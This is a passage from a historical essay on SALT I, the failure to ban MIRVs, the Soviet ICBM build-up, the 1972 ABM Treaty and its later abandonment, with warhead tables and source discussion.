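The limits on missile size were also loose. Neither side could convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They did agree that the dimensions of a silo could not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, but a silo 15 percent deeper and 15 percent wider would have 52 percent more volume. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace some of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger by volume according to *SALT I Revisited* (1979), published by the Heritage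 Foundation, a think tank critical of SALT. The SS-11 carried one warhead or, in later versions, three that could not aim at separate targets. The SS-19 carried six MIRVs. The Heritage Foundation treated this as proof that the Soviet Union had no interest in restraint. The American delegation had announced that it would regard a missile of this size as heavy, but the Soviet delegation had refused to accept the definition, so the SS-19 did not clearly violate anything the two sides had agreed.

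### Three warheads in one silo

The United States could add thousands of warheads without adding a launcher. It had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older Titans. The briefing notes put the Minuteman force at about 1,100 warheads without MIRVs and about 2,100 once the planned number of Minuteman III missiles was in place. They add that fitting MIRVs to the rest of the force would provide nearly 1,000 more. The two steps together would add about 2,000 warheads to 1,000 missiles, which implies that each Minuteman III carried three warheads instead of one. The planned force then works out as follows:

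- 550 missiles with three warheads each: 1,650
- 450 missiles with one warhead each: 450
- total on 1,000 launchers: 2,100

With the Titans, the total is 2,154, close to the 2,200 or so that Podvig gives for all American ICBMs in the mid-1970s.

The effect was greater at sea. Each of the 41 American missile submarines had 16 tubes, so with one warhead per missile it could attack 16 targets. With the new Poseidon missile, which carried ten warheads, it could attack 160. According to the briefing notes, the Navy could put another 1,500 to 2,000 warheads on its submarines if it accepted a shorter range. Together with the remaining Minuteman missiles, that left room for some 2,500 to 3,000 warheads beyond those already planned, all of which the agreement allowed.

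### How the chance to ban MIRVs passed

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965. His officials justified it as a way to get past Soviet missile defences and to add firepower cheaply. McNamara, still defence secretary, and the State Department came to oppose it because they expected the Soviet Union to respond with its own MIRVs. Kieninger's study, based on American archives, traces the attempts to stop the programme.

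The timing mattered because each side could observe the other's flight tests, in which a missile with MIRVs releases several warheads towards different points. But once the missile is in a silo, a satellite can photograph the silo and cannot count the warheads inside. American intelligence made this distinction in an estimate of July 1968. A ban on flight tests could therefore work without inspectors, but only if it began before a country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them. After that, the country could deploy them without further tests, and checking the number of warheads on each missile would require on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused.

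The first American MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a ban but kept quiet to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under their instructions for the coming talks, the delegation was to refer any Soviet proposal to stop MIRV tests to Washington, which left a ban possible. Later that month, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented the talks from starting. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the American position, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences.

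Nixon took office in January 1969, and in April Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, urged him to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it, arguing that it would limit the president's options. By mid-June the United States had carried out seven tests of MIRVs on Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more for the following year. A moratorium that spring would have interrupted the test programme about a quarter of the way through.

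Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and Nixon's choice to lead the negotiations, went further than Brooke. His "Stop-Where-We-Are" plan would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and missile defences. Smith argued that both countries already had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack. His agency also thought that the Soviet Union would eventually gain more from MIRVs than the United States, because Soviet missiles were larger. In 1969 it predicted that each heavy SS-9 could carry eight warheads by 1978, so 400 of them would carry 3,200, enough to threaten every Minuteman silo.

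In the summer of 1969 Smith warned his colleagues that if an agreement covered some weapons and left out others, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels," and a government might fool itself into thinking it had accomplished something. Some of Kissinger's own staff found the plan attractive. The new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, conceded in June that a MIRV ban would serve American interests, but he had changed his mind by September. Nixon did not let Smith present the plan to the Soviet delegation. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November, Smith had no authority even to ask for Soviet views on MIRVs. Neither delegation raised the subject before the talks ended in December.

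Congress kept pressing, and in April 1970 the administration finally offered a ban. The Soviet delegation answered with its own.

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet counter-offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal favored the side that made it. Under the American proposal, the United States, which had tested MIRVs for almost two years, could have kept producing a working design and stored the warheads, while the Soviet Union could not have tested at all. Under the Soviet proposal, Soviet engineers could have caught up on testing while the United States stopped producing a weapon it had nearly finished.

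Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in Moscow. This fits the evidence better than the more innocent explanation in the briefing notes of 1972. According to the notes, the United States chose to limit testing and deployment because these were the easiest activities to verify, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that a production ban needed. Asking for inspections to check deployment made some sense, since satellites could not see inside a missile. But the administration could have proposed a test ban alone, and a committee of presidential advisers under John McCloy told Nixon in May 1970 that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. Nixon had also told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

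The United States finished its main series of MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. A test ban after that would have left the Americans with proven MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none, so Moscow had no reason to want one. Smith looked for another chance to restrict MIRVs that winter and again in July 1971, when the Soviet delegation asked about a complete ban on missile defences. Such a ban would have removed one of the main justifications for MIRVs. Nixon blocked the idea because he did not want to reopen negotiations on a comprehensive agreement.

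### The case against a ban

The Joint Chiefs opposed a moratorium for reasons that did not depend on wanting more warheads. They thought it would require the United States to trust an unpredictable adversary without a treaty's protections, and the informal pause in nuclear testing had collapsed in 1961. Pentagon planners also doubted that they could monitor Soviet work on missile defences, and they wanted MIRVs in case those defences proved better than expected.

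A test ban was also hard to define because some satellites manoeuvre in space and release several objects, much as a MIRV does in a test. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records that a government panel on MIRVs had failed to find wording that would ban the tests but still allow American reconnaissance satellites. One official at the meeting was unhappy with this result and intended to write a definition himself, so he evidently thought the problem could be solved.

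Cost also mattered. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the growing Soviet force when many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, quotes Laird in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) and notes that Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. Krepon accepts that verification and domestic politics played a part but thinks neither was decisive. He believes officials in both capitals wanted MIRVs and designed their proposals to avoid a ban.

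Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan in 1969, but there are some reasons to think it might have. Soviet engineers had not yet tested MIRVs, and a freeze would have stopped a competition in which they were several years behind. The Soviet leadership also wanted strict limits on missile defences, which the plan offered. But the Soviet Union began developing its first MIRVed missile, the SS-18, in 1969, and two more in 1970. Podvig describes a fierce debate among Soviet officials and missile designers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, known as the "small civil war". It ended in a decision to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, mainly so that more warheads would be available for retaliation after an American attack.

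An American offer in early 1969 would have arrived during that debate and might have strengthened the officials who opposed MIRVs. By the time the two sides exchanged proposals in April 1970, the American programme was nearly complete and the Soviet one was under way. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. Even so, he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have persuaded the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a strict limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. His doubts are reasonable, but the administration never found out whether such a deal was possible, because it did not make an offer that it wanted Moscow to accept.

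### The Soviet build-up

In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force.

The table below uses Podvig's figures, which come from the papers of a Soviet official who advised on the defence industry. It covers only ICBMs and leaves out the oldest types. A cluster of warheads that cannot be aimed at separate targets counts as one warhead.

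| Year | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,254 | 1,254 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 1,416 | 3,156 | 2.2 |
| 1985 | 1,397 | 6,109 | 4.4 |

By 1985, 778 missiles, a little over half the force, carried 5,500 of the warheads. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in warheads on land-based missiles. American ICBMs had carried about 2,200 in the mid-1970s. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall because it had so many on submarines and bombers. These numbers exclude short-range weapons, so they are not total stockpiles.

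Comparisons made when the agreement was signed are less reliable. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote in June 1972 that the launchers the United States was allowed would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union then had no MIRVs and fewer than 2,400 launchers under the ceilings, so his Soviet figure must include something else, such as clustered warheads, bombs or weapons not yet deployed.

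The growth on land worried American strategists because MIRVs let an attacker destroy missile silos in a surprise attack with far fewer missiles. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it needs 2,000 warheads to attack 1,000 Minuteman silos. That would take 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, more than the entire Soviet ICBM force, but only 200 missiles with ten warheads each, which would leave the attacker most of its force. A common estimate among American analysts in the late 1970s was that 210 Soviet missiles could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs. Judged by the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims, avoiding a war that neither side wants, the freeze had left the more dangerous part of the competition unrestricted.

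Podvig's evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than it looked. American intelligence believed that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of a target. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated 350 to 400 metres, which is a large difference when the target is a hardened silo. He calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy Minuteman silos in 1991 had only just reached the level that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. He also argues from the records that the Soviet programme was meant for surviving an attack and striking back, since Moscow spent heavily on hardened silos, mobile missiles and early warning but abandoned a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate.

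The United States still developed the MX (a new MIRVed ICBM) and the Trident II submarine missile partly in response to the fear. Competition in warheads thus led both sides to build new weapons, even though neither had gained the ability to disarm the other.

### Vladivostok and Kissinger's regret

Kissinger began trying to limit Soviet MIRVs less than a year after the Interim Agreement. In May 1973 he proposed ending tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with MIRVs on its ICBMs. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately described the American position that summer as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered the Soviet Union more launchers in total if it accepted fewer missiles with MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers.

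President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped his demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. The ceiling was high enough to allow more than 9,000 warheads on 1,320 missiles, if each carried about seven, as Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs did in 1985. American critics complained that the agreement also left the Soviet Union with larger missiles, and the two governments could not agree on how to treat cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. Ford did not complete the treaty, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, took over the negotiations.

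After the meeting, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon does not believe him, arguing that everyone involved in the decision knew it would lead to more warheads and more vulnerable silos, and that Nixon and Kissinger preferred those risks to giving up MIRVs.

The documents in Kieninger's study largely support Krepon. Smith's agency had predicted that the SS-9 would carry eight warheads, and in June 1969 Kissinger discussed early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme with Nixon, mainly as a problem for his effort to prevent a ban. But Kissinger does seem to have misjudged how quickly the American advantage would disappear. He had expected the technological lead to last through the agreement, yet by 1973 he was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage.

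### The price of support

Nixon wanted Congress to approve the Interim Agreement, though he did not need the Senate to ratify it as a treaty, and he had to keep the Pentagon's support. According to the Defense Department's history, the Joint Chiefs based their support for the talks on continued development of new offensive weapons. On 6 June 1972, less than two weeks after the signing, Defense Secretary Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress rejected money for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons.

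Later that month William Rogers, the secretary of state, raised the matter with Nixon and Kissinger. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, a transcript of a White House tape, shows that Rogers understood Laird to be demanding the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. Nixon wanted both weapons but disliked the threat. He feared a quarrel with senators who favoured lower military spending, while Rogers worried that Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who wanted more of it, would delay approval until he had seen the defence budget. They decided to say that the agreements and the weapons each deserved support on their own merits. The briefing notes nevertheless paired the two, as Laird had, by asking Congress for early approval of the agreements and strong support for both weapons programmes.

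The bargain resembles the safeguards that Kennedy promised in 1963, but its effect is easy to overstate. The government was already developing the B-1 and the submarine that became Trident when it signed the agreement, so Laird's pressure may have protected or accelerated them but did not create them. He also did not get everything he wanted, since Carter cancelled the B-1. Kieninger claims that the agreement forced the administration to put more money into strategic weapons, and the Pentagon history says that it "exacerbated" arms racing because it left MIRVs unlimited and explicitly permitted modernization. Neither shows how much less the government would have spent without an agreement.

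In September 1972, Congress also urged Nixon to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The demand for equal numbers gave the side with fewer launchers a reason to resist any ceiling below its rival's total unless the rival made cuts.

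### What the two countries would have built without the freeze

The agreement barely constrained American launchers. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in the 1960s and had no plans to build more silos. Its new submarine was not due until the 1980s and could not have been ready before 1978 even with a crash programme. Nixon told Rogers and Kissinger that the United States was giving up no offensive weapons that Congress would have funded. He had used the same argument to win over sceptical Republicans, so he had a motive to play down American concessions, but the plans support his claim. According to the briefing notes, the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting American ones.

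Whether the freeze interrupted the Soviet ICBM programme depends on which years are used to project the trend. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a White House memorandum that put the Soviet force at 900 ICBM launchers in 1968. Podvig counts 1,254 in 1970, a rise of about 177 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had about 2,180 in 1977, five years after signature, instead of the actual 1,416. On that projection, the freeze prevented more than 750 launchers, or about 1,700 warheads at the 1977 average of 2.2 per launcher.

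But Soviet construction had slowed well before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement. Podvig's total rose by only 39 between 1970 and 1972. If that slower trend had continued, the Soviet Union would have had about 1,390 modern launchers in 1977, slightly fewer than it actually had, so the freeze would have prevented none. The high output of missile factories is consistent with this slowdown, because a new missile can go into an old silo. The briefing notes concede that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more ICBM launchers.

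The talks, which opened in November 1969, might have caused the slowdown if Soviet planners stopped starting new silos because they expected a limit. But the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States and was turning to missiles with several warheads. Podvig attributes the limits on the Soviet programme to internal factors, above all the cost of converting silos, and "not necessarily" to arms control. The plans he found called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, close to the 6,109 in place in 1985. The planners set these targets during SALT and might have allowed for a freeze, but nothing in his account suggests that they wanted many more launchers and gave them up.

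American forecasts are a poor substitute for this evidence. In December 1966 McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, which was about 350 too low. In 1974 American intelligence erred in the other direction, projecting between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. An official who relied on the 1974 forecast would have credited any limit with preventing thousands of warheads that the Soviet Union never planned to build.

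A critic writing during the debate over approval, whose essay appears in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), rejected such projections. He wanted to compare the agreement with the balance when the talks began. By that standard the United States had lost ground, because the Soviet force grew during the negotiations. This is a fair way to judge the talks, but not the effect of the freeze, since most of the growth in ICBM launchers came before it.

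The dates are also evidence against the idea that the freeze pushed the two countries into MIRVs. The United States approved its programme seven years before the agreement, and the Soviet Union began developing its first MIRVed missiles two or three years before it. Smith's warning about permitted channels correctly predicted that the competition would move into warheads, but both governments had already decided to build MIRVs, so the agreement did not cause most of the growth in warheads. The stronger criticism is that the negotiators had a chance to include MIRVs and left them out.

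The agreement is most likely to have constrained the Soviet submarine force. In the briefing notes, American officials estimated that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, compared with the 62 that the agreement allowed. If so, the freeze prevented about 20 submarines. But these officials were trying to win support for the agreement, and their estimate assumed that construction would continue at the same rate, when Soviet yards might have slowed down anyway. The Soviet Union also had to dismantle old launchers to reach its full allowance at sea, though it would probably have retired many of them soon. In the same notes, the officials described Soviet submarine missiles as too small and inaccurate to threaten American silos, so the weapons that the agreement most likely reduced were among the least useful for a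 surprise attack.

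## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Of the early agreements, it is the most likely to have constrained both sides. In 1969 the United States planned missile defences at twelve sites, but it finished only one. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the rest, so the treaty does not account for the whole difference.

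### Why limit defences

Although interceptors only destroy weapons that someone else has already fired, they give a rival that relies on retaliation a reason to add warheads, possibly a great many.

Suppose a government wants 200 warheads to reach their targets after absorbing an attack. If the other side has no interceptors, it needs 200 surviving warheads. If the other side has 400 interceptors, and each has an even chance of stopping one warhead, it needs 400 surviving warheads. A cautious planner who doesn't know how well the interceptors work may assume that they never miss and ask for 600. If a treaty allows only 100 interceptors, the same planner would ask for 300.

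The extra warheads would also be useful in a surprise attack, so the other side would have a reason to respond with more interceptors or more missiles of its own. Kissinger made a version of this argument to members of Congress in June 1972, telling them that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), some American officials had wanted to reach an agreement on defences first because they expected strict limits to ease the pressure to build more missiles.

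Even a weak defence could be dangerous. A full attack would overwhelm it, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) reports that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, warned in November 1969 that a thin system could grow into one that made a first strike easier. Interceptors around missile silos are less threatening, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate. But Semenov distrusted these too, since a site deep inside the United States could also protect other targets nearby and become the start of a national system.

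In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would let the Soviet Union do more damage in response to an American first strike. He thought the prospect of that damage might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Supporters of a ban could agree that it would have this effect and still favour it, because they wanted both leaders to hesitate.

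### The terms

The treaty allowed each country two areas with missile defences, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and contain up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers, for a national total of 200. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut this to one area and 100 interceptors. According to the protocol, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, the cut would create better conditions for a permanent agreement on offensive weapons.

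The negotiators also tried to stop either side from preparing a larger system in secret. They limited radars as well as interceptors, because a country with a national network of suitable radars could add interceptors later. The treaty text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed two large radars and 18 smaller ones around the silos. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. Neither side could make anti-aircraft missiles able to intercept long-range missiles, put several warheads on one interceptor or build launchers that reloaded automatically. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) also lists a ban on developing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

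Technologies that did not yet exist were harder to cover. In August 1971 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, urged Nixon to limit all missile defences, including any future laser systems. He warned in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1971) that the agreement would otherwise be "just a temporary truce" until better defences arrived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed such restrictions, and Kissinger wanted to postpone the matter because future systems would not be a practical problem until the 1980s. Nixon sided with Smith on most points but kept the right to research and develop lasers on fixed land sites.

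The Soviet delegation objected at first. One of its members, Aleksandr Shchukin, said that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". By February 1972 the two delegations had agreed on a statement to accompany the treaty, under which the two governments would discuss how to limit any defence "based on other physical principles" that either side created. The negotiators took more care over defences that nobody could build than over MIRVs, which the United States had already tested.

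The treaty had no expiry date, unlike the five-year Interim Agreement. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the Senate approved the treaty on 3 August 1972 and it came into force two months later.

### Safeguard and the Moscow system

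The Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow in the mid-1960s. The Joint Chiefs and their allies in Congress pressed President Johnson for an American system, and in 1967 he approved a light one called Sentinel. His defence secretary, McNamara, announced it in a speech in which he also spent some time explaining why missile defences were dangerous. He presented Sentinel as protection against China, which had no long-range missiles yet, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union.

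Nixon revised the plan in March 1969 and renamed it Safeguard. It called for 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors, according to Kieninger. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads and explode near incoming ones. Nixon wanted to protect some of the Minuteman silos and to stop small attacks, such as an accidental launch or a strike by China. In August the Senate split evenly on an amendment that would have banned Safeguard but allowed research on other systems. Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

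Congress then paid for work at two missile fields, Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD* (Spiers, 1970) records that the Pentagon still wanted all twelve sites in January 1970. The treaty allowed defenses at only one missile field, so work at Malmstrom stopped. It also permitted a site around Washington, but Congress would not fund it, and the United States gave it up in the 1974 protocol. Within a year or two of the protocol, after learning that the Army planned to take Grand Forks out of operation, Congress closed the site over the Ford administration's objections.

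The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow and did not build a second one, but it may not have wanted much more. In August 1970, almost two years before the treaty, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for Moscow's defence. They thought it had probably recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors or use them up.

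### Why there was no complete ban

In June 1970 four of the government's science advisers compared the possible limits on defences and preferred a complete ban. They called it "the least costly, the least complex, the most stable" option and probably the quickest to negotiate. By then the United States had made an offer that left the Moscow system in place, and it spent the next two years trying to improve on that offer.

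| Date | American proposal | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Defence of the two capitals only | Accepted |
| August 1970 | Capitals only, or no defences | Capitals only |
| March 1971 | Four American missile fields and Moscow | Capitals only |
| July 1971 | A choice of the capital or three missile fields | Capitals only |
| September 1971 | A choice of the capital or two missile fields | One capital and one missile field each |

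The sequence comes from Burr's collection of declassified documents. Nixon and Kissinger apparently expected Moscow to reject the first offer, and a rejection would have helped them persuade Congress to fund more sites. Instead the Soviet delegation accepted it, though the United States was building nothing around Washington. Kissinger admitted in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites he was demanding. He was demanding them because the administration had already requested them from Congress and because he thought they would pressure the Soviet Union. The final compromise came out of a conversation on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland in April 1972, when Raymond Garthoff of the American delegation suggested one site of each kind.

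A complete ban came up again in July 1971, though accounts differ on who raised it. Kieninger writes that Semenov sounded out the Americans, while Burr writes that Smith approached Semenov with permission from Kissinger, who gave it mainly to placate Smith. The two versions cite different cables, and both men may have returned to the subject over several days. Either way, Semenov was interested in private, but in the formal meetings his delegation kept asking for the defence of capitals only.

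Smith argued that a ban would help the United States retaliate, since its missiles would not have to get past the interceptors around Moscow. It would also make a hidden upgrade of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles less worrying. At a meeting of senior officials on 9 August, only the representative of Smith's own agency supported proposing a ban. John Irwin, the deputy head of the State Department, changed his mind the next day and supported it too, but on 12 August Nixon told Smith not to pursue it.

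Nixon's stated reason was that a ban would conflict with the understanding he had announced on 20 May 1971, under which the two governments would negotiate limits on defences alongside a freeze on offensive weapons. Irwin saw no conflict, and he seems to have been right, because the announcement had not specified what the limits on defences would be.

Other reasons mattered more. The Joint Chiefs opposed a ban, and Nixon feared that senators who supported Safeguard would turn against the talks if an agreement threatened the sites they had voted for. Kissinger also doubted that the Soviet Union was serious, apparently because its ambassador had never mentioned a ban in their private talks. Kieninger adds that the White House and the Pentagon were protecting the MIRV programme. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, had written in July 1970 that if the Soviet Union kept a defence around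 Moscow, it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress".

Nobody established whether Moscow would have torn down its existing system. It had passed over a ban in August 1970, but it could then choose an alternative that let it keep everything it had. Smith kept pressing for a ban, and in September 1971 he tried to have the treaty's preamble name one as the "ultimate aim". *Smith's Backchannel on Using ABM Ban in Preamble* (Sonnenfeldt and Smith, 1971), written by two of Kissinger's staff, called this "another ploy" to get around Nixon's decision. (The second author was K. Wayne Smith, not the negotiator.) Nixon had promised that a ban would come up in a later round of talks, but the White House did not revive it.

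### Whether Safeguard was already dying

Congress may have been about to limit missile defence even without the treaty. Safeguard had survived by one vote in 1969, and later technical assessments were unfavourable. In early 1970 the president's science advisers reported that Safeguard would make little difference to the number of Minuteman missiles that survived a Soviet attack. That April, Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that the radars could not distinguish warheads from balloons and other decoys. A year before the treaty's final terms took shape, Kissinger's staff estimated that, on fairly pessimistic assumptions about the Soviet force in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles.

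The administration privately accepted that it had lost the argument over Safeguard. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* states that Congress would not fund the full system "under any circumstances" and that even four sites drew support mainly as a "bargaining chip". The notes were meant to defend the agreements, so the administration had a reason to make the alternative look poor. But Kissinger's staff had told him much the same in January 1971, when there was no agreement to defend. They even valued a treaty limiting missile defenses to capitals as a "plausible rationale" for dropping the four-site plan.

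Congress probably prevented most of the eleven planned sites that the United States never finished. The treaty clearly stopped one, Malmstrom, where work was under way. If Congress funded Safeguard mainly as a bargaining chip, it might have cut the programme even sooner without the talks.

This comparison assumes that the Soviet Union would have kept to its one system whatever the United States did. If it had started building defences around other cities, Congress might well have changed its mind. In 1967, a Soviet system around a single city was enough to push Johnson into approving Sentinel, against the advice of scientists who had helped to hold it off two years earlier. The treaty made such a reversal less likely, but how much less depends on Soviet intentions, and the evidence on those is mixed. The briefing notes claim that the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive system without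 an agreement, but the CIA's 1970 report describes a government that was already cutting back.

### More warheads all the same

The treaty did much less to slow the growth in warheads, which was the other half of the argument for limiting defences. Both countries kept deploying MIRVs. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, judges that the arms race "didn't skip a beat" when the treaty ruled out national defences. He argues that removing one reason for MIRVs left two others, the growth of the Soviet missile force and the wish to aim at more of the other side's weapons.

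A single Poseidon submarine, with its 160 warheads, could have exhausted the 100 interceptors around Moscow even if none missed, so not all of the 41 American missile submarines needed MIRVs to overcome that defence. The briefing notes of 1972 called limits on Soviet defences critically important for American missiles, but the administration did not treat the weaker Soviet defence as a reason to build fewer warheads.

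Burr thinks the treaty "may have marginally reduced" the competition in offensive weapons. That is possible, since a race to build defences would have given both militaries an argument for more warheads, but he does not estimate how many. A limit on defences agreed before the first MIRV flew in 1968 would have better tested whether limiting defences slows the competition in offensive weapons.

### The revival of missile defence

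Later American efforts to escape the treaty are better evidence that it constrained something. Both governments were still interested in defences. The treaty allowed them to keep testing on agreed ranges, and the Pentagon went on studying lasers and a system designed specifically to protect silos.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included weapons in space. The treaty banned developing such weapons as well as deploying them. Reagan said the traditional reading of the treaty "could interfere with and set us back in what we were trying to accomplish". Government lawyers produced a looser reading that would allow development in space. Several of the treaty's negotiators rejected it, and the Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

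The Reagan administration would not have needed to reinterpret the treaty if its terms had not been an obstacle. The treaty probably did not keep defences out of space in the 1980s, because nobody had a working system to put there, but it did limit which tests the United States could carry out and so may have slowed the research.

The constraint became clearer around 2000, when American officials wanted to deploy a defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton postponed the decision that September, partly because Russia and China objected. In 2001 his successor, George W. Bush, postponed tests that Pentagon lawyers admitted would be inconsistent with the treaty. His administration also wanted interceptors in Alaska, far from the one missile field where the treaty permitted them.

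Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. A few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, construction began at a site near Delta Junction, Alaska, that the treaty had prohibited. The speed suggests that the treaty had delayed this project, though by months or a few years rather than the full thirty. For a quarter of a century after closing Grand Forks, the United States had not used the 100 interceptors it was allowed. But 100 interceptors would have been of little use against thousands of Soviet warheads, so the country may still have wanted a larger system.

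The United States put the first interceptors into silos in Alaska in 2004. By the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had permitted at one site. The system still broke the old limits because it was designed to defend the whole country, the kind of defence the treaty was meant to prevent.

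## Whether the limited treaties led to deeper ones

Supporters of the Limited Test Ban Treaty and SALT I usually concede that both left a great deal out but defend them as first steps. Kennedy called the test ban "an important first step" in July 1963. Forty years later, Kimball and Boese defended it in the same terms, as a precedent for later treaties and an example of bitter adversaries pursuing a common interest. Deeper agreements came 24 to 33 years after the test ban, mostly as the Cold War was ending, so the early treaties may have had little to do with them.

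| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | No underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Took effect in December 1990 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | Never took effect |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 |
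| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | July 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II | January 1993 | No MIRVs on ICBMs | Never took effect |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | No nuclear explosions of any size | Not in force |
| New START | April 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

### From the 1963 pledge to a full test ban

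The preamble of the Limited Test Ban Treaty set the goal of ending all nuclear tests. The next limit on testing came eleven years later, for reasons that had little to do with that goal. Nixon and Brezhnev had a summit planned for mid-1974, and SALT II would not be ready in time. Nixon also wanted to show that he still controlled foreign policy during the Watergate scandal. According to the National Academies, the two governments could agree quickly on a limit on the size of underground tests if it was high enough to avoid a dispute over inspections and leave the weapons laboratories room to work. They chose 150 kilotons, about three times the average yield of an underground test. They also agreed that "one or two slight unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations.

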